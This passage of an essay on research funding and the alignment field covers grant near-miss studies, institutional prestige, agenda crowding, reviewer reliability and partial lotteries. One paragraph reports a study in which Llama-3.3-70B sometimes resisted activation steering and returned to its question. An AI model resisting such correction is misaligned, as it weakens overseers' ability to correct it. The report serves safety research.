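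The replication supports this explanation. Among people near the cut-off who applied again five years later, those who had been rejected the first time had more citations than those who had been funded. The difference disappeared when the comparison included everyone near the cut-off, whether or not they applied again. There was also no difference at any funder when the gap between applications was ten years. One of the replication's public reviewers points out that the five-year effect seems to come from only one of the six funders, the Austrian Science Fund. Wang and colleagues may still be right about the NIH, but selection is the more likely explanation in general.

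The Dutch and American findings are compatible because they concern different outcomes. Bol and colleagues measured money and promotions for all applicants near the funding cutoff, while Wang and colleagues measured citations per paper among those who stayed. A rejection can push some people out while the rest write better-cited papers on average. Suppose 85% of the narrow winners and 72% of the near-miss applicants remained active. The near-miss group's higher hit rate would then roughly offset its greater loss of people, and the two original groups would produce about the same number of hits.

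A funder can use the result without settling the dispute. A researcher who narrowly missed a grant a few years ago and is still doing research is at least as good a bet as one who narrowly won.

### Prestigious universities

A university can affect a career for longer than a single grant does. *Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention* shows that about a fifth of universities trained 80% of the American faculty who have US doctorates. In six scientific and technical fields, researchers at elite institutions had published 8.5% more papers and received 62.1% more citations by mid-career than researchers elsewhere, according to *Untangling the network effects of productivity and prominence among scientists*. The gap could exist because elite universities improve people's work or because they hire people who would have done well anywhere.

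Yan and Ni (2026), in *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies*, followed 11,535 faculty members who moved between US research universities from 2011 to 2020. They compared what each person published after the move with a projection of that person's earlier publication trend. Output stayed within about 5% of the projection, and citation impact fell slightly in later years. Even people who moved to a more prestigious university saw no lasting gain. The clearest change was that movers worked with more new co-authors.

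Projecting a trend can hide a real benefit of moving, because universities tend to recruit people whose output is rising. If that rise was about to level off, the projection will be too high. But Yan and Ni also matched movers with similar colleagues who stayed in the same department, and again found almost no difference in output or citations. For established faculty, the best reading is that prestigious universities mostly attract productive people and do little to make them more productive.

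Much of the other recent evidence on prestige fits either explanation. *Foreign-trained faculty and the collaborative organization of high-impact U.S. science* (2026) finds that faculty who trained abroad write more papers that reach the top 1% by citations, but that this lead almost disappears in comparisons within the same university, field, rank and year. Highly cited work therefore clusters at certain universities, which could happen either because they improve their researchers or because they choose them well. In *The Tilted Playing Field for Women in Science*, Rusti, Hussain and colleagues (2026) find that authors at the ten top-ranked universities are about four times as likely as others to have more than 100 papers in leading venues, and that outside the top 100, women gain much less from a higher-ranked university than men do. They say their data cannot establish causes.

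The best evidence that prestige helps comes from first jobs. Way, Morgan and colleagues (2019), in *Productivity, prominence, and the effects of academic environment*, used data on 2,453 computer scientists to compare pairs with similar training and similar records before they were hired. On average, the one who got the more prestigious job published 5.1 more papers over the next five years and received 344 more citations. In pairs with similarly prestigious jobs but different training, the one from the more prestigious PhD programme received more citations but did not publish more papers. Hiring committees may have seen promise that the earlier records did not show, for example in recommendation letters, so some of the apparent benefit could come from prestigious departments hiring stronger researchers.

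A researcher's early position may affect later work through the size of the research group it provides. *Labor advantages drive the greater productivity of faculty at elite universities* (Zhang, Wapman and colleagues, 2022), a study of 78,802 faculty members, found that professors at prestigious universities have larger groups because those universities have more funded PhD students and postdoctoral researchers. These larger groups account for most of the extra papers that professors there publish. The number of papers professors write without members of their group increases little with prestige.

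A first job seems to matter more than a later move, perhaps because a new professor has to build a group from nothing, while an established one already has collaborators and methods. That can't be the full explanation, because Yan and Ni found no lasting gain in output for assistant professors either. Together, the studies make it fairly likely that a good first workplace leads to more papers by providing more people to work on them, but the evidence that it makes each paper better is weak.

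### How newcomers enter alignment

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of applicants who narrowly got into alignment training programmes or fellowships with those who narrowly missed out. The size of any early advantage in alignment is therefore unknown, though such an advantage is plausible.

Mentors are probably the most important way a researcher's early position affects later work. The MATS training programme places newcomers with established researchers, and an older list of the work it supported consists largely of mentors' names and their projects. The list includes Neel Nanda's interpretability research, Owain Evans's tests of whether models understand their own situation, and John Wentworth's mathematical work on what kinds of agents selection tends to produce. MATS called this a "diverse portfolio" of agendas that might prove useful in different worlds. Choosing mentors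 therefore also means choosing agendas. A newcomer who is equally interested in debate and interpretability, but who gets a place with an interpretability mentor, will learn interpretability tools and probably write a first paper with them. The next employer will then see the newcomer as an interpretability researcher.

Good mentors may also improve people's prospects, but the evidence from science is only correlational. *Early coauthorship with top scientists predicts success in academic careers* links early work with a leading scientist to later success among 22,601 researchers in four disciplines. Leading scientists can choose promising students, so the link would exist even if they taught those students nothing. The sample includes only people whose careers lasted at least twenty years, so it can't show whether a good mentor stops people from leaving.

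Location matters because much of the field works in or near London and San Francisco. *The role of professional networks and institutional prestige* finds that scholars' first career moves within a country often follow both personal and institutional connections, while most first moves abroad follow neither. So people can move abroad without contacts, but someone who already lives near an alignment group has more ways to join. A residential programme could reduce this advantage by giving newcomers from elsewhere some contacts.

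If extra staff explain much of the advantage of a prestigious university, the equivalent in alignment may be engineers, computing power and access to unreleased models. A newcomer at an AI company can run experiments that an equally able independent researcher can't run. After two years the company researcher will probably have the stronger record, and a funder who attributes the difference to talent will add to an advantage that came from starting position.

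The share of a training programme's alumni who go on to work in alignment can overstate the programme's effect. If 80% do, but 60% of alumni would have done so anyway, the programme has changed the path of only one in five. Comparing alumni with all rejected applicants isn't much better. In the replication, a raw gap of 11 percentage points between winners and losers shrank to 2 near the cut-off, and a training programme that selects carefully could overstate its effect just as badly. Alumni counts also can't show whether a programme changed which agenda people work on, unless it asked them about their plans before they started.

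Programmes could find out more by keeping the scores of applicants they nearly accepted and contacting them two years later. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the Dutch one on applications (40% against 59%), a study would need about 105 people on each side of the acceptance line. Detecting a difference between 18% and 20% would take about 6,000 on each side, far more than the field could supply. UK AISI's first Alignment Project round had 60 funded projects and 41 rejected finalists, so even a search for a large effect would have to pool several rounds or programmes. Organisers could also ask some newcomers to work briefly for two mentors with different agendas before choosing one. This would imitate the narrowing of topics that goes with hot streaks, but nobody knows whether arranging it deliberately would help.

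In the meantime, funders can probably help most by keeping good rejected applicants from giving up. Bol and colleagues suggest telling them how close they came, which costs almost nothing. Canada's health research agency goes further by giving bridge grants to some highly ranked applicants it could not fund. This may be one reason early winners had less of an advantage there, according to the replication.

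A possible deadline strengthens the case for doing this. The Dutch funding gap was only about €40,000 after four years and took another four to reach €180,000, so the way funding compounds may matter little if the important work has to happen soon. Researchers leave much faster than funding gaps grow. In the first year after the NIH's decision, near-miss applicants were already 11.2 percentage points less likely than narrow winners to still be active.

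## Why effort gathers on a few alignment agendas

Alignment researchers have dozens of agendas to choose from, but most of their conference papers belong to a few. The best recent count comes from *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a study of how AI safety research treats racial harm. Silva used language models to screen the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. The models identified 2,182 papers on the safety of highly capable AI systems and assigned each to one of 19 topics.

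| Topic | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% |
| Adversarial robustness (resisting deliberately misleading inputs) | 127 | 5.8% |
| Safeguards | 124 | 5.7% |
| Scalable oversight | 113 | 5.2% |
| Agent foundations | 37 | 1.7% |
| Scheming and deception | 14 | 0.6% |
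| Control (preventing harm by a model that may be trying to cause it) | 2 | 0.1% |
| Ten other topics | 184 | 8.4% |

The first three topics account for 72% of the papers. Agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025 because the rest of the field grew. Silva found 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, so those shares work out to six agent foundations papers in 2020 and about eight in 2025.

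These figures cover only what the main conferences accept. Silva left out workshop papers, and many alignment researchers publish on blogs or in company reports. Silva found two papers on control in six years, while Arb Research's survey lists 22 pieces of work on it from a single year. The figures also depend on how safety is defined. Only 27% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had earlier classified as safety research fell into Silva's safety class. Most of the rest were about reliability or general machine learning.

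Arb Research's rough headcounts also show people concentrated in experiments on existing models. It estimates that 100 to 200 people work on reverse-engineering models, one of fourteen kinds of research it lists under looking inside them. None of the eight theoretical agendas with a headcount has more than ten people. Neither count covers money, and the headcounts can't be added up to a total because, according to *Methodology*, the same person can appear under several agendas.

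### Wentworth's selection argument

An agenda may attract many researchers simply because it is good. Another explanation, from Wentworth (2024) in *The Field of AI Alignment*, is that the field keeps people who work on easy problems and loses people who work on hard ones.

Wentworth imagines two newcomers with similar backgrounds. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it actually knows. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. If she had stayed, she might have burned out or lost her funding. Bob works on debate. He soon gets some small results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him. Bob's results are easy to see, while it is hard to measure how much either of them has reduced the risk from AI. If this happens to enough people,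 most of the field ends up working on problems where it is easy to get results.

Suppose 100 newcomers split evenly between a hard problem and an easy one. Each year, 20% of those on the hard problem and 80% of those on the easy one produce results, and everyone else leaves. After one year, 10 people remain on the hard problem and 40 on the easy one. After two years, the numbers are 2 and 32. The hard problem's share has fallen from 50% to about 6%, regardless of how valuable it would be to solve.

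If the funder judged people after two years instead of one, it would help only a little. Even if everyone working on the hard problem were excellent, 64% of them would still have nothing to show.

Wentworth thinks selection is only part of the explanation, because many newcomers glimpse the hard part at the start, see no way to begin, and turn to something easier. Later they find a reason for doing so, such as the hope that near-term AI systems will solve the harder problem for them. Wentworth's remedy is to recruit people with about the technical skill of a physics postdoc and let them form a community mostly separate from the existing field. This proposal is the weakest part of the argument, because it rests mainly on Wentworth's own impression of who makes progress, and a reviewer of the post says it gets the technical background of MATS participants wrong.

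### What would confirm it

We can't tell from paper counts whether Wentworth is right. Agent foundations produced about six conference papers a year, which could have come from the same few people or from newcomers replacing those who gave up. The growth elsewhere also has a simpler explanation. Silva links it to the arrival of chat models, which gave researchers something new to attack and train. Someone who knows machine learning can start on that work without first learning decision theory.

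Counting work by agenda can also hide the drift that Wentworth describes. Arb Research lists nine recent pieces of work on extracting latent knowledge and six on debate, so by this count Alice's topic is no more neglected than Bob's. But many of the people on Alice's topic may be studying versions of the problem that are manageable with today's models. If so, the field could have stopped working on the hard problem while still publishing work under its name.

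Following newcomers for several years would be more informative. Experts could rate each person's first problem for difficulty and importance before anyone knew the results. If Wentworth's argument is right, people on harder problems will quit or switch sooner than equally able people on easier ones, and funders will renew grants for visible output even when the experts thought the problem unimportant. An easy first step would be to ask the groups behind the agendas on Arb Research's inactive list why they stopped.

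The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where agent foundations began, is a prominent case that fits the first step of the argument. It turned from technical research to communications and policy in 2024, after its leaders, like Alice, had concluded that the research was unlikely to succeed in time. But this doesn't show that selection shaped the rest of the field, and MIRI's leaders may have been right to stop.

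### Is visible progress a good guide?

The reviewer who disputes Wentworth's account of MATS also argues that much of what Wentworth criticises is researchers correctly prioritising tractable problems. A problem on which nobody has made progress may be important, but it may also be badly posed or impossible to solve in the time available. Nobody can measure risk reduction directly, so past progress is often the best sign that more work will achieve something.

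Wentworth accepts that the easy problems may turn out to be the right ones, so the disagreement is about how much a result on each kind of problem is worth. In the example with 100 newcomers, people on the easy problem get results four times as often. Moving people there is a mistake only if a result on the hard problem reduces risk by more than four times as much. Wentworth thinks the easy results are worth almost nothing for aligning a superintelligence, which would make the hard problem better at nearly any success rate. Someone who thinks alignment will come from many partial improvements would see a much smaller difference in value between the two kinds of result.

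Debate doesn't fit Wentworth's argument well. Beth Barnes's experiments with it were the kind of tangible work that keeps Bob in the field, yet they uncovered a serious obstacle that nobody has removed. So people can find a hard problem by working on an easy one. This helps only if they publish the obstacle and somebody then works on it, and Wentworth's argument gives a reason to doubt that anybody will.

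Visible progress is good evidence that researchers can answer the question they have chosen, but much weaker evidence that the answer matters. A funder should therefore want both a record of results and an argument for why those results would still hold in more capable systems. Bob may well have such an argument, but there is a risk that nobody will ask him for it.

### Researchers who don't "stack"

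Nate Soares of MIRI has almost the opposite worry, that alignment researchers "don't seem to stack": adding more of them doesn't complete any one approach much sooner. If they did stack, four times as many skilled people would finish in about a quarter of the time. Instead, Soares argues, each able newcomer with original ideas starts a new direction. Soares thinks Eliezer Yudkowsky's research and Paul Christiano's do little for each other, and that Wentworth's arrival didn't speed up either. Assistants and good administrative support might double a research leader's pace, but Soares tried several ways to get leaders to combine their efforts and failed.

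Soares's explanation is that the range of possible approaches is very wide, and people need an intuition to guide them through it, which two people rarely share. Soares considers this a normal and healthy way for a field to begin, but worrying if time is short. If every approach would eventually work but needed 30 years, adding ten more would not produce a solution any sooner.

This is compatible with the crowding in the paper counts, because Soares is describing the few people who start new directions, while the counts also include everyone else. Most interpretability researchers do build on shared tools and openly available models, which is also a good reason for newcomers to join them.

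The obvious reply to Soares is that trying several paths helps when nobody knows which is shortest. The 30-year example is the worst case because all its paths are equally long. The table shows the expected wait for the first success under that assumption and two others. In all three, a single path takes 30 years on average.

| Separate paths | Every path takes exactly 30 years | Anything from 10 to 50 years is equally likely | Success is equally likely in every year |
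|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 years | 30 years | 30 years |
| 4 | 30 years | 18 years | 7.5 years |
| 9 | 30 years | 14 years | 3.3 years |

In the last column, four people working separately finish in a quarter of the time, as they would if they had stacked. In the middle column, each new path helps less than the one before, and the wait never falls below ten years. Research that requires a long series of steps is closer to the first column, while a search for one missing idea is closer to the last. Soares grants that paths differ in length and that adding more helps somewhat, so the disagreement is about how much their lengths differ.

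The calculation favors parallel search by assuming that every path eventually works and that the paths' lengths are unrelated. If all nine paths depend on the same mistaken belief about future AI systems, pursuing all nine is no better than pursuing one. New directions are most useful when they come from people who think differently from those already in the field.

### AE Studio's neglected approaches

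AE Studio, a software consultancy, has deliberately looked for such directions. It originally planned to spend its profits on brain–computer interfaces, partly to make people clever enough to solve alignment. By 2023 it had decided AI was advancing too quickly for that and started an alignment team.

AE Studio argued that researchers had explored only a small part of the possible approaches, and that the popular agendas might be local maxima, meaning that small changes wouldn't improve them even though something very different would work better. It proposed taking "many shots on goal" and listed ten ideas, including working out how the brain produces empathy and building something similar into AI, using signals from people's brains to train models, and lobbying governments to fund alignment research. It also offered small prizes for other people's suggestions.

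An idea may be neglected because it is bad, but AE Studio suggests a more favorable explanation for the neglect of the idea behind its empathy work. Many alignment researchers trained in mathematics or computer science and know little recent cognitive science. They may also confuse learning from the brain with assuming that advanced AI will work like one. If this is right, the idea was neglected because of who entered the field rather than because people had tried it and failed. The company admits that this is a guess and that many of its ten ideas may be misguided.

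The empathy idea led to research on self–other overlap, which involves training a model to represent itself and others in similar ways so that it will be less likely to deceive them. AE Studio proudly notes in the history of this period on its website that Yudkowsky called its work "not obviously stupid".

More recently, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues used steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it is writing, to push models off topic (*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, 2026). Llama-3.3-70B sometimes broke off, acknowledged the problem and returned to the question, even though the steering was still on. It recovered in 3.8% of cases, compared with less than 1% for the other models tested. The team also identified 26 internal features that help to cause the recovery. Some researchers want to use steering to make models safer, and a model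 that resists it would be harder to correct. The resistance is still too rare to be a serious obstacle, but it could become one.

The steering result is useful, but although the search began with neuroscience, the result came from interpretability, the largest topic in Silva's count, and relied on that field's tools. Funding unusual people therefore won't necessarily fill the gaps between agendas, though an outsider may notice something that specialists missed.

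In its entry on the company, *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, Arb Research estimates that about 15 people work on this. According to the entry, they look for methods that improve both a model's alignment and its capabilities. AI companies are more likely to adopt such methods, but requiring both improvements excludes any approach that makes a model safer but reduces its performance. It could also speed up the development of dangerous systems.

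### The UK institute's underrated areas

UK AISI tried something similar with much more money. The Alignment Project launched with over £15 million and said it had deliberately chosen areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. It wanted experts from many fields to contribute and expected them to go straight to their own subject, so it arranged its research questions by academic discipline. The list runs roughly from most theoretical to most empirical, and applicants may also propose work outside it.

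This could fill a gap that arose because the right specialists had never heard of alignment. A complexity theorist can look up the questions in complexity theory without first joining the alignment field's social circle. Wentworth also wants new people from other disciplines, but the institute brings them in without separating them from existing researchers.

The choice of areas is harder to assess. The list's emphasis on the institute's own work is clearest in scalable oversight, the subject of many of its alignment questions but only 5% of the papers in Silva's count. A small area isn't necessarily underrated, though, and most researchers think their own area deserves more attention, since they chose to work on it. The Alignment Project plans to develop the other areas further.

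The institute's main product so far is the 60 projects from its first round. According to AE Studio, it also funds the continuation of the work on steering resistance, after a private foundation funded the first stage. The two attempts to counter crowding are therefore less independent than they look. To help show whether it has widened the field, the institute could report how many grant holders were new to alignment and how many would have done the same project without the grant.

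### Shared evidence and shared incentives

People may gather on interpretability because they have all seen the same promising results. If so, a funder who moved them to a less promising agenda for the sake of variety would make alignment less likely, at least until diminishing returns made extra work on interpretability no more useful than work on the other agenda.

Researchers may also gather on interpretability because it leads to papers, grants and jobs. Concentration for this reason calls for correction, because the rewards would attract people even if the work did little to reduce risk. An early lead can then reinforce itself, as in Pólya's urn, because a large agenda has more mentors to take on students, and each new student makes it larger.

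AI companies have the clearest incentive to prefer some agendas to others. Wentworth imagines a chief executive who consults two safety thinkers, one who believes that alignment is incompatible with racing to build powerful AI and one whose views might just about allow it. The executive adopts the second view and carries on racing. *What just happened?*, a 2026 essay, similarly argues that a "pragmatic" style of alignment research helped the three leading companies advance AI capabilities in the name of safety. Training methods that make a model follow instructions also make it a better product, so companies would pay for many of them even if they had no concern about catastrophe. Some of these methods may still reduce risk, but a philanthropist has little reason to fund work that a company would do anyway.

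Outside the companies the evidence is more ambiguous. Silva found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics, compared with 69% of papers on AI ethics. This would fit with conferences favouring results that reviewers can check quickly, but researchers who cared nothing for publication might also choose automated tests because they are cheap and easy to repeat. AE Studio claims that fewer than one in ten alignment researchers expect today's methods to solve the problem before AI reaches human level, though the company has an interest in the claim because it promotes itself as finding alternatives. If the claim is true, many people are working on methods that they expect to fall short. They could still be choosing sensibly, because a method that solves a tenth of the problem may be better than anything else they could work on.

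The best way to separate the two explanations is to change researchers' incentives without changing the evidence they have. A funder could randomly assign new grant holders to three years or six months of support, then compare what they work on. If those with longer grants choose harder problems, short grants are part of the cause. If both groups choose the same problems, the researchers probably believe in them.

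Funders can make failure less damaging for people like Alice. After a few months she knew why her problem was hard and which ideas didn't work, but she had nothing that a funder would count as a result. If her funder had asked for a clear account of the obstacle and counted it as a result, she might have kept her grant, and the next person to try the problem could have started where she stopped.

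## How well reviewers pick research, and when a lottery does better

Alice could have kept her grant if her reviewers had recognised that her work was worth continuing. Most funders rely on this kind of judgement. Experts score the proposals, and the funder pays for the highest-scoring ones until the money runs out. This makes sense only if the scores have predictive validity, meaning that scores given before the research starts predict how well it turns out.

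### What grant scores predict

In US heart research, review scores barely predict which funded grants will produce highly cited papers. Haining Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, reviews the evidence, including a study by Lauer and colleagues of 6,873 grants that the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded over thirty years. Lauer's team measured how well the institute's rankings distinguished grants that produced a paper in the top tenth by citations from grants that did not. The area under the curve was 0.52, which means that a randomly chosen successful grant would have a better ranking than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

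Reviewers' scores sometimes predict results better elsewhere. At one funder of biological research, scores for 227 projects correlated moderately with later citations. But a systematic review of 105 studies concluded that grant review predicts performance weakly at best, and that its clearest effect is a bias against innovative work.

Most of these studies cover only the proposals that won, because a funder scores every application but usually sees results only from the ones it pays for. This makes reviewers look worse at picking research than they are. Suppose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with later results across all applicants, and the funder pays for the top fifth. The winners' scores are all high and so vary less, which lowers the correlation among them to about 0.26.

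This doesn't fully explain the heart institute's figure of 0.52, because the area under the curve among winners in the same example would still be about 0.64. The lower figure suggests either that scores predict little at any level, or that reviewers can spot hopeless proposals but can't tell which of the good ones will succeed. We can't tell which is true from data on winners alone. A funder could do without reviewers if scores predict little at any level, but if reviewers can spot hopeless proposals, they should screen those out and stop ranking the rest.

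A US stimulus law once let the institute fund 165 grants that it would normally have rejected. Their citations per million dollars did not differ clearly from those of 458 grants that had met the usual cut-off. The comparison doesn't prove the two groups equal, and the stimulus grants were smaller and shorter, which may have raised their citations per dollar if the first dollars in a project achieve the most. Still, the result is consistent with reviewers being unable to rank applications close to the cut-off.

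### Would other reviewers have agreed?

A score can't predict much if it depends heavily on who gave it. Graves and colleagues (2011) took the individual scores behind 2,705 Australian grant applications and simulated what would have happened with other reviewers. Only 9% of all applications won every time, and 59% of the 620 that had originally won lost in at least some simulations. An application that lost just once in a thousand simulations would count toward that 59%.

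Panel discussion doesn't seem to help much. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) describes a Finnish study in which two panels assessed the same proposals. After discussion, agreement between the panels was 0.23, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Averaging the outside reviewers' scores gave the same 0.23. In American experiments, discussion increased agreement within each panel but reduced it between panels.

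Adding reviewers works better, for the same reason that a longer track record is stronger evidence about a researcher. Heyard and colleagues report how consistently assessors on five Swiss panels scored fellowship proposals. Differences between proposals accounted for only 31% of the variation in scores in science and engineering, and 50% in biology. With the lower figure, the formula used earlier for track records gives a reliability of 0.57 for the average of three assessors and 0.93 for the average of all 29 on that panel. These panels scored the middle group of proposals, which should be the hardest to tell apart, so three assessors might do better on a full pool.

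Reliability does not guarantee predictive validity, however, because if 29 people share a mistaken view of where their field is going, they will reliably agree on the wrong proposals.

### Golden tickets

Some funders worry that averaging reviewers' scores leads them to reject brilliant proposals that one reviewer loves and the others dislike. A golden ticket lets a single reviewer overrule the panel. Since 2017 Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has given each of its reviewers one vote that guarantees funding for a proposal, and the US National Science Foundation proposed trials of the idea in its 2027 budget request. Golden tickets could benefit many proposals, since in one Swiss funding call 53 of 239 rejected proposals had at least one assessor who rated them above the funding line.

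When 605 experienced reviewers rated mock assessments in an experiment, the riskier ones got more scattered scores, so disagreement may be a sign of ambition. That is a reason to give weight to an unusually high score, even when other reviewers disagree. But the high score may also be a mistake, and averaging is meant to cancel mistakes out.

Haining Wang tested the idea at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference that publishes reviewers' scores even for papers it rejects. Researchers can still cite a rejected paper if it is posted or published elsewhere, so Wang could measure how rejected papers fared. Wang used 10,625 papers rejected between 2017 and 2024, excluding 2020 because the scoring scale was different. Wang supposed that the conference could accept up to 10% more papers each year and compared five ways of choosing them from the rejected papers. The outcome was each paper's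 citation percentile among that year's submissions, usually based on two years of citations.

| Rule | Papers it picks | Gain over a lottery, in percentile points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | Highest average among the rejected papers | 6.63 (4.11 to 8.66) |
| Highest score | Highest score from any one reviewer | 5.61 (3.59 to 8.47) |
| Disagreement | Most widely spread scores | 1.91 (−0.26 to 4.29) |
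| Lone enthusiast | Largest gap between the top two scores, adjusted for the average and the number of reviewers | −1.12 (−3.58 to 1.02) |
| Lottery | Random | 0 |

With the largest number of extra places, ranking by average score beat the lone-enthusiast rule by 7.75 points (interval 4.35 to 11.09), and the lone-enthusiast rule did about as well as a lottery, to within five points either way. With half as many places, the estimate was too imprecise to show whether the rule and the lottery were that close. Wang chose the five-point margin after seeing preliminary results.

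Wang also paired papers that had the same year, average score and number of reviewers, but where only one paper had a reviewer who rated it good enough to accept. In the 698 pairs with citation data for both papers, the difference was 0.17 points. For a rejected paper with an average of 5, it apparently makes little difference whether the scores were 5, 5 and 5 or 8, 4 and 3.

The gap of 7.75 points probably overstates the case against real golden tickets. Wang's lone-enthusiast rule removes whatever the average score already shows, which is the right way to test whether enthusiasm adds information but not how people would use a ticket. A reviewer with only one ticket would probably use it on a favourite, and picking papers by their highest score did almost as well as picking them by their average. Real tickets may therefore beat a lottery, but the study gives no reason to think they would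 beat funding the runners-up, which requires no new procedure.

Even the best rule, picking by average score, helps only a little. Its gain of 6.63 points is about a quarter of a standard deviation, so a paper picked this way would get more citations than a randomly drawn rejected paper roughly 57% of the time. Grant reviewers also have less to go on than the ICLR reviewers did, because they see only a plan rather than a finished paper.

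Wang found citation records for only 70% of the rejected papers, but the ranking of the rules held up under three assumptions about the rest. The study's main limitation is that it measures outcomes in percentiles, which hide extreme success. A paper with 5,000 citations may sit only a point or two above one with 500. Funders want golden tickets to find rare breakthroughs, and a rule could match a lottery on average percentile while finding more of them. If most of the value in alignment lies in one or two agendas, the average is a poor guide to whether a rule would find them.

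Programme directors at ARPA-E, a US energy research agency, choose projects without being bound by a review panel. They favour proposals that divide reviewers, and the projects they choose show no significant loss in short-term performance. This is mildly encouraging for regranting, which also relies on one person's judgement.

### Judging alignment proposals

Nobody appears to have published reviewers' scores for alignment grants alongside the later results. The closest evidence is from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which studied whether AI models can judge safety proposals and first had to establish how well people can. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, with four researchers scoring each proposal.

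When two researchers scored the same pair of proposals separately, they preferred the same one only 53% of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated, each would have picked the better proposal about 62% of the time. After the researchers discussed the proposals in pairs and revised their scores, their agreement with people outside the pair was no higher, at 49%.

These figures may be too pessimistic, because a model had already filtered the proposals for quality, which would make them harder to tell apart. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where the team also posted *TASTE*, calculated that the researchers had only about ten minutes for each proposal, including discussion. More time would have helped with the 17% of disagreements that came from misreading the text. It would have done less for the 23% that came from different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would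 carry over to other systems, or the 21% that came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently. These last two kinds of disagreement also divide whole agendas.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the chosen answers 77% of the time, but that figure describes the easy cases. Funders also have to decide on the difficult ones, for which 53% is the better guide. On the 92 pairs, the best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the chosen answers 60% of the time, and no other model clearly beat chance.

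This test measures how often a model agrees with experts, not how often it picks the project that would succeed, so a low score doesn't prove bad judgement. Nobody has carried out the projects in the 92 pairs to see which were worth doing. Suppose the experts pick the better proposal 70% of the time, a model picks it 75% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on only 60% of pairs, so a model with better judgement than the experts could have got Fable 5's score. This is unlikely to be what happened, since swapping the order of two proposals moved some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. A high score doesn't prove good judgement either, because a model could earn one by copying a mistake that most experts share.

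Models look much better on a test that measures research results. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave them eight open-ended AI research problems and let them design experiments, which a separate coding agent ran. Claude Opus 5.5 outperformed the best human attempts by a margin equivalent to getting the same results with less than half the computing power. But Sherburn chose the problems, which funders have to do themselves, and each problem had a score that the models could use to track their progress. *TastyBench* (2025) came closer to testing the choice of problems by asking models to predict how fast papers would gather citations. The models did badly, though *TastyBench* notes that citations may be a flawed measure.

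TASTE doesn't cover the largest choices, which are between whole agendas. Its proposals came from four-month projects in three experimental areas: control, scalable oversight, and the study of models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned. If people who work in these areas agree so little about short projects, there is little reason to trust a panel's ranking of agent foundations against interpretability.

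### The Swiss draw

A partial lottery is a draw among proposals that have passed a quality review. Funders in New Zealand, Germany, Austria and Switzerland have tried versions of it. Supporters usually argue that chance already decides many grants, so funders may as well admit it. Fang and Casadevall called the existing system "in essence a lottery without the benefits of being random" when they proposed a partial lottery in 2016.

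The method that Heyard and colleagues developed for the Swiss National Science Foundation uses a draw only where reviewers cannot separate the proposals. It treats each score as the sum of an overall average, the proposal's quality, the assessor's strictness and random error. From all the scores together, it estimates the probability that any one proposal is better than any other. These probabilities give each proposal an expected rank:

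ER(i) = 1 + the sum, over every other proposal k, of the probability that k is at least as good as i

Suppose a funder has three proposals and money for two. The probability that A is better than B is 0.9, that A is better than C is 0.95, and that B is better than C is only 0.55. A's expected rank is 1 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 1.15, B's is 1 + 0.9 + 0.45 = 2.35, and C's is 1 + 0.95 + 0.55 = 2.5. A funder who went by expected rank would give the second grant to B, though B is only slightly more likely than not to be better than C. It is more honest to fund A and draw lots between B and C.

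With more proposals, the foundation sets a provisional funding line at the last proposal it can afford. For each proposal, it calculates a range that has a 50% chance of containing the true rank. It funds proposals whose whole range lies above the line, rejects those whose whole range lies below it, and enters the rest in the draw. It holds no draw if there is a clear gap at the line.

The 50% figure was a political choice to keep the draws small. A 95% range would be much wider, so it would put many more proposals into the draw. Whether proposals "cannot be told apart" therefore depends partly on how much luck a funder is willing to accept. The model corrects only for assessors who are harsher or kinder than others, and it can't detect a bias that all of them share.

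### Effort wasted on applications

Lotteries can also save applicants' time. Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, treat a grant programme as a contest in which researchers spend effort to make their proposals look better than their rivals'. Good ideas are easier to write convincing proposals for, so the contest helps funders find them, but much of the effort only changes who wins.

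A simplified version shows how large the waste can be. Suppose 100 equally good researchers compete for ten grants, each worth 100 days of work to the winner. If reviewers always notice a little extra polish, everyone has a reason to polish slightly more than the others, until the contest is no longer worth entering. At that point researchers spend an average of ten days each, or 1,000 days in total, which is as much as all ten grants are worth.

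In Gross and Bergstrom's model, researchers have ideas of different quality, and those with the best ideas still benefit overall from competing for grants. But when only a few proposals win, the effort wasted on writing proposals can be comparable to the total value of the funded research. If researchers also want grants for prestige or promotion, they compete harder, and a small grant programme can do science more harm than good. The real waste is probably smaller than in the model, because some of the planning that goes into a proposal improves the research.

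A partial lottery makes extra polish pointless once a proposal is good enough to enter the draw. If reaching that standard takes two days, the 100 researchers spend only 200 days in total. But the saving may not last. A one-in-ten chance of a grant worth 100 days is worth ten days on average, and applying takes only two, so more people will apply. Once there are 500 applicants, each has a one-in-fifty chance and the total is back to 1,000 days. A lottery therefore saves effort only if the quality review keeps the number of applicants down or few people are able to apply.

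Funders can reduce the waste without a lottery by asking for a short application first. UK AISI did this in the first round of the Alignment Project, and most of the people who had to write full proposals won a grant.

### When to draw lots

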